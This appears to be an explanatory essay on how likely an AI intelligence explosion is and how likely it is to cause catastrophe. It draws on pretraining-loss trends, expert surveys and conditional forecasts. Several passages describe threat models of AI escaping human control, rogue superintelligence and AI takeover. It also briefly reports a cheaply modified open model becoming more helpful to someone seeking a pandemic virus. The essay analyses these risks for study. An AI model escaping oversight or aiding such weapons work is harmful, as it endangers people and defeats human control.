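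Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, r could be below 1. A company that suddenly gains a large AI workforce will make faster progress for a while, just as it would if it hired thousands of people. The acceleration then fades unless better AI keeps enlarging the workforce fast enough. A single doubling of speed can't show whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

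Chan and colleagues say that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, METR likewise thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

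### The fall in pretraining loss

A different kind of evidence appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. On the company's own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics.

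In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

The feedback loop probably didn't cause most of this change. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. That would produce a sudden fall without much help from AI. It would also mean the old rate was unusually slow, so the factor of seven would exaggerate how much progress has sped up.

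The curve may mislead in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern that its shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about these later stages and publishes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

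OpenAI reports in a footnote, perhaps the most relevant part of its account, that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. The comparison is reasonable, because researchers in both fields sometimes overlook simple ideas for years. But a computer can check a proof without running an experiment, whereas an idea about pretraining has to be tested on a model. If those tests must be large, the shortage of computing power that worried Whitfill and Wu would slow these advances.

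### Is an explosion still improbable?

AI now does much of the research at leading companies and has probably made it faster, and the central estimates of r for language models are above 1. Critics therefore no longer have good reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion as merely conceivable, as they could in 2015, when nobody had seen AI do AI research.

These estimates are too uncertain to show that an explosion is more likely than not. But someone who gives it less than a 1% chance must be more than 99% sure that something will stop the loop, such as expensive experiments or tasks that AI can't learn. The evidence for these obstacles is much too weak to justify that, even when they are considered together. The evidence doesn't support a 95% chance of an explosion either, since that would require being almost as sure that none of them will stop the loop.

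Better data could narrow the range, especially data on how fast efficiency improves when computing power stays fixed and how much researchers achieve with small experiments. Most of this information is available only to the AI companies, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports.

The probability also depends on what people decide to do. At Tadepalli's central estimate, slowing efficiency progress by about 6% would prevent an explosion in his model. At the top of his range, people would have to slow it by more than half.

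## Surveys and conditional forecasts: from an explosion to a catastrophe

Economic models can help estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, but nobody has equations for what it would do to people. Most of the available figures on that therefore come from asking experts, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

### What researchers think of the explosion argument

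The best-known figures come from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw only some of the questions.

About 300 of the researchers read a short argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. The table compares their answers with the 2016 answers to the same question, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

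| The argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About an even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Opinion hardly changed, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. These answers aren't estimates of P(explosion), because the argument supposes that AI does nearly all the research and concludes only that progress "could" speed up. Someone might agree with it and still think nobody will ever automate that much research.

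AI Impacts asked other participants to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. The survey's overall forecast was a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. Someone who accepted that forecast and the 20% estimate would see about a 10% chance that such machines will arrive by 2047 and set off a dramatic speed-up within two years.

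For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, more to learn their reasons than to collect numbers. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. The study defined an explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, often citing a shortage of computing power.

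Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path from present coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Academics have incentives too. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, so the two groups would differ even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind.

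The interviews help us understand these disagreements, but they can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, choosing some because they had written about self-improving AI and finding others through recommendations, so we can't conclude that 80% of AI researchers consider automated research one of the gravest risks.

### Two different questions about catastrophe

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion could lead to a catastrophe. Dangerous technologies could arrive faster than defences against them, people could lose control of AI systems they can no longer oversee, or one state or company could gain enough of a lead to escape all checks on its power. But slow experiments and supply chains might delay the new technologies, AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up in time to preserve a balance of power.

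Most surveys collect estimates only of P(C), the overall probability of a catastrophe. For example, AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Two researchers can both answer 5% and hold very different beliefs. Suppose one gives an explosion a 10% chance and thinks it would be fatal half the time. The other is certain that an explosion is coming but thinks it has only a one in 20 chance of being fatal. If neither sees any other danger, both will answer 5%. But if an explosion began, the first should raise her estimate to 50%, while the second would have no reason to change his. If they both became convinced instead that an explosion had only a 1% chance, her estimate would fall to 0.5% and his to 0.05%.

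To tell these two people apart, a survey has to ask for P(C given A). AI Impacts came closer when it asked 2,704 researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Their median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a mean answer of 18% to a similar question in an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013. The mean was 24% among people from conferences on human-level AI, but 8% among the most-cited AI researchers. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports that about 68% of the participants in that earlier survey came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Both surveys also concern human-level AI, which could arrive without an explosion.

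A small pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to the right question. Eight experts, who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, during some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress three times as fast as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they supposed that AI had outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the two groups' disagreement about the antecedent.

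The disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts about the consequences was much harder to remove. Both groups also considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The experts mostly assumed that such fast progress would mean human-level AI and enormous changes. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

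So these superforecasters, like those who assessed Carlsmith's premises, gave low estimates mainly because they doubted the later steps. But there were only 18 of them, and on several questions their answers differed by factors of hundreds or more, so another 18 might have given quite different medians.

The institute also runs a much larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

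| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecast probability of a catastrophe this century is five times as high if AI progress is assumed to be rapid. That conditional probability is not quite P(catastrophe given explosion), since AI could reach the level in the rapid scenario at a steady pace, and an explosion could take it much further. The catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, but it is also smaller than extinction.

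The panel hasn't supplied a probability for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that experts gave it a 23% chance, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone who expected 23% of the panel to choose it could also be nearly certain that most members wouldn't. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the error.

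The panel's June 2026 update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, concerns timing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. On the condition that they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote such dates without the condition, but someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. The update didn't cover the chance of an explosion or a catastrophe.

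### Combining the two probabilities

None of these studies supplies every number needed to apply the law of total probability, but an example with invented inputs shows how the numbers would combine. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if there is an intelligence explosion and 2% if there isn't. The table uses three values for P(explosion). The highest, 49%, is the share of Tadepalli's simulations that ended in an explosion, though he warned against reading it as a probability.

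| P(explosion) | Risk through an explosion | Risk without an explosion | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.98% | about 2.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 49% | 9.8% | 1.02% | about 10.8% |

A critic who lowers P(explosion) from 49% to 10% removes nearly two-thirds of the total risk. Lowering it again to 1% removes less than half of what is left. Someone certain that no explosion will happen still faces a 2% risk, and ignoring that risk would be denying the antecedent. To dismiss the total risk, a critic has to argue against the 2% as well. If she had good reasons to replace it with 0.01%, the total in the top row would be about 0.2%, and her doubts about an explosion would matter a great deal.

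In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks many people make this mistake with a different antecedent, rogue superintelligence, meaning machines that escape human control and pursue their own ends. People who find this implausible often dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. Nielsen thinks the more basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it, whether or not it went rogue.

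Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about an apocalypse and attacked people with the nerve gas sarin. An AI that helped such a group would be doing what its user wanted. Developers can train an AI to refuse, but he cites an experiment in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars modifying a freely available model and made it much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

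Suppose that rogue AI accounts for half of the risk in every row of the table. Someone who becomes certain that AI will never go rogue should then halve the totals, to about 1.1%, 1.9% and 5.4%, not reduce them to zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise treats AI takeover as one of several dangers, along with destructive technologies, concentrated power and the permanent entrenchment of one group's values.

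Nielsen's own route to catastrophe is also open to doubt. It requires a "recipe for ruin", a weapon that is cheap, easy to make and able to destroy humanity, and he acknowledges that nobody knows of one. Governments could also restrict laboratory equipment and screen orders for viral DNA. He considers this the best sceptical reply, but fears that superintelligence would produce new dangers too quickly for governments to respond. People can reasonably disagree with him about that. He is criticising people who have considered only the rogue machines.

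### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from an asteroid. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, which has never happened and which no tested theory describes. Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as little more than guesses. They think a government needs a better justification for restricting people's freedom, and should prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

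A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve this problem, because mistakes about rare events are hard to detect. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to events that really have a chance of one in 10,000. After 300 such questions, probably none of the events will have happened, but there would be a 5% chance of that even if 1% had been right every time. So even though her estimates were 100 times too high, it would take about 300 questions to gather decent evidence of the error, and nobody can test her on that many existential risks.

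The surveys also contain signs of unreliability:

- AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The first group's combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 and the second's by 2116, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.
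- The median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% when the cause was "future AI advances", but 10% when it was people's inability to control advanced AI. The second cause is narrower, so its probability should be no higher.
- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar question that organisers put to an audience at Harvard. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event.
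- In a forecasting tournament in 2022, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even without the seven people who answered zero.

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' median of 5% is too high because worried researchers were keener to take part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence against that kind of bias, but it also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety.

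AI Impacts admits that the forecasts probably aren't very reliable, but gives two reasons to collect them. The surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which people used to deny. Governments also have to rely on guesses, because leaving a technology alone depends on a judgement about its dangers just as much as regulating it does. AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as a reason for urgent further study instead of acting on the exact figures.

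Experts have made large mistakes about AI progress too, often by expecting too little. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the test had only 15 problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Claude proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, in a form that a computer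 could check step by step. These mistakes are a reason to distrust confident claims that an explosion is far away, but they are not direct evidence of how dangerous one would be.

Conditional forecasts can make the guesses easier to test. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a method of finding earlier events that would change a forecaster's estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose a forecaster puts that risk at 5%, but would raise it to 17% if an event happened by 2030 and lower it to 2% if it didn't. To be consistent, she must give the event a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. In 2030 everyone will know whether it happened, and a series of such predictions would show how good her judgement is. Her figures of 17% and 2% would remain untested, so this only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor.

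Nielsen compares the current debate to climate science in the early twentieth century. Two leading scientists, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, trusted different simple models and so disagreed about whether people could warm the planet. Satisfactory models came only decades later. Better models of AI may eventually settle some of the disagreement, though perhaps not soon enough to be useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should choose a policy because the risk is 10% instead of 5%. Their own test still allows governments to adopt many policies, such as reporting rules for AI companies, which make sense at either figure. Strict limits on progress are harder to justify this way, especially since the same panel expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*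 mentions a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

### Why speculative risks stay worrying

People who worry about existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to study. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that we should expect this even if those risks are no more dangerous than the others. Researchers can study climate change with tested models and past temperature records, but to study AI that pursues harmful goals, they have to rely on rough analogies, vague concepts, and experiments on systems that may differ greatly from later ones.

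Suppose there are five possible dangers, and each has a 10% chance of being a major threat. Researchers can find out whether four of them are major threats, but not the fifth. About two times in three, all four will turn out to be harmless. The fifth will then be the most likely major threat of the five, still at 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

In that case, it would be rational to worry most about the fifth danger, because 10% is more than zero. But there would also be a 90% chance that better evidence, if anyone could get it, would show that this danger was harmless too. So someone can be right to work on the risk from AI while expecting people in the future will probably think she worried too much.

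This reasoning applies to people who start with a low prior (the probability they assign before looking at detailed evidence) and find the arguments about AI suggestive but far from conclusive. Others start near 50% and ask for evidence that AI *won't* kill everyone. When the evidence is weak, both groups stay close to where they started, which may explain much of the spread in their estimates.

One reader objected that 10% is too high for a danger that merely sounds plausible. Suppose further study lowers the probability of 99 out of 100 such dangers to 1% and shows that the other is certain. The right starting probability would then be about 2% (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.99%). The reply was that 10% is meant only for the few most plausible dangers. Overpopulation may have deserved that figure in the 1960s and 1970s, when many serious people feared it, but the collapse of honeybee populations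 would start below 1%.

The explanation also requires that few dangers deserve a starting probability as high as 10%. If researchers could settle 50 such dangers instead of four, the chance that all 50 were harmless would be only about 0.5%. They would almost certainly find at least one real threat, which would replace the speculative one at the top of the list.

Another reader argued that AI deserves a much higher starting figure, perhaps 50%, if it is likely to become more powerful than people, whether or not anyone can describe how it would kill them. Great power is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how its holder will use it. Nuclear weapons have given a few governments the means to kill a large part of humanity since the Cold War, and they haven't done so. This is evidence against a figure as high as 50%, but it is weak because it comes from a single technology that has always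 been under human control.
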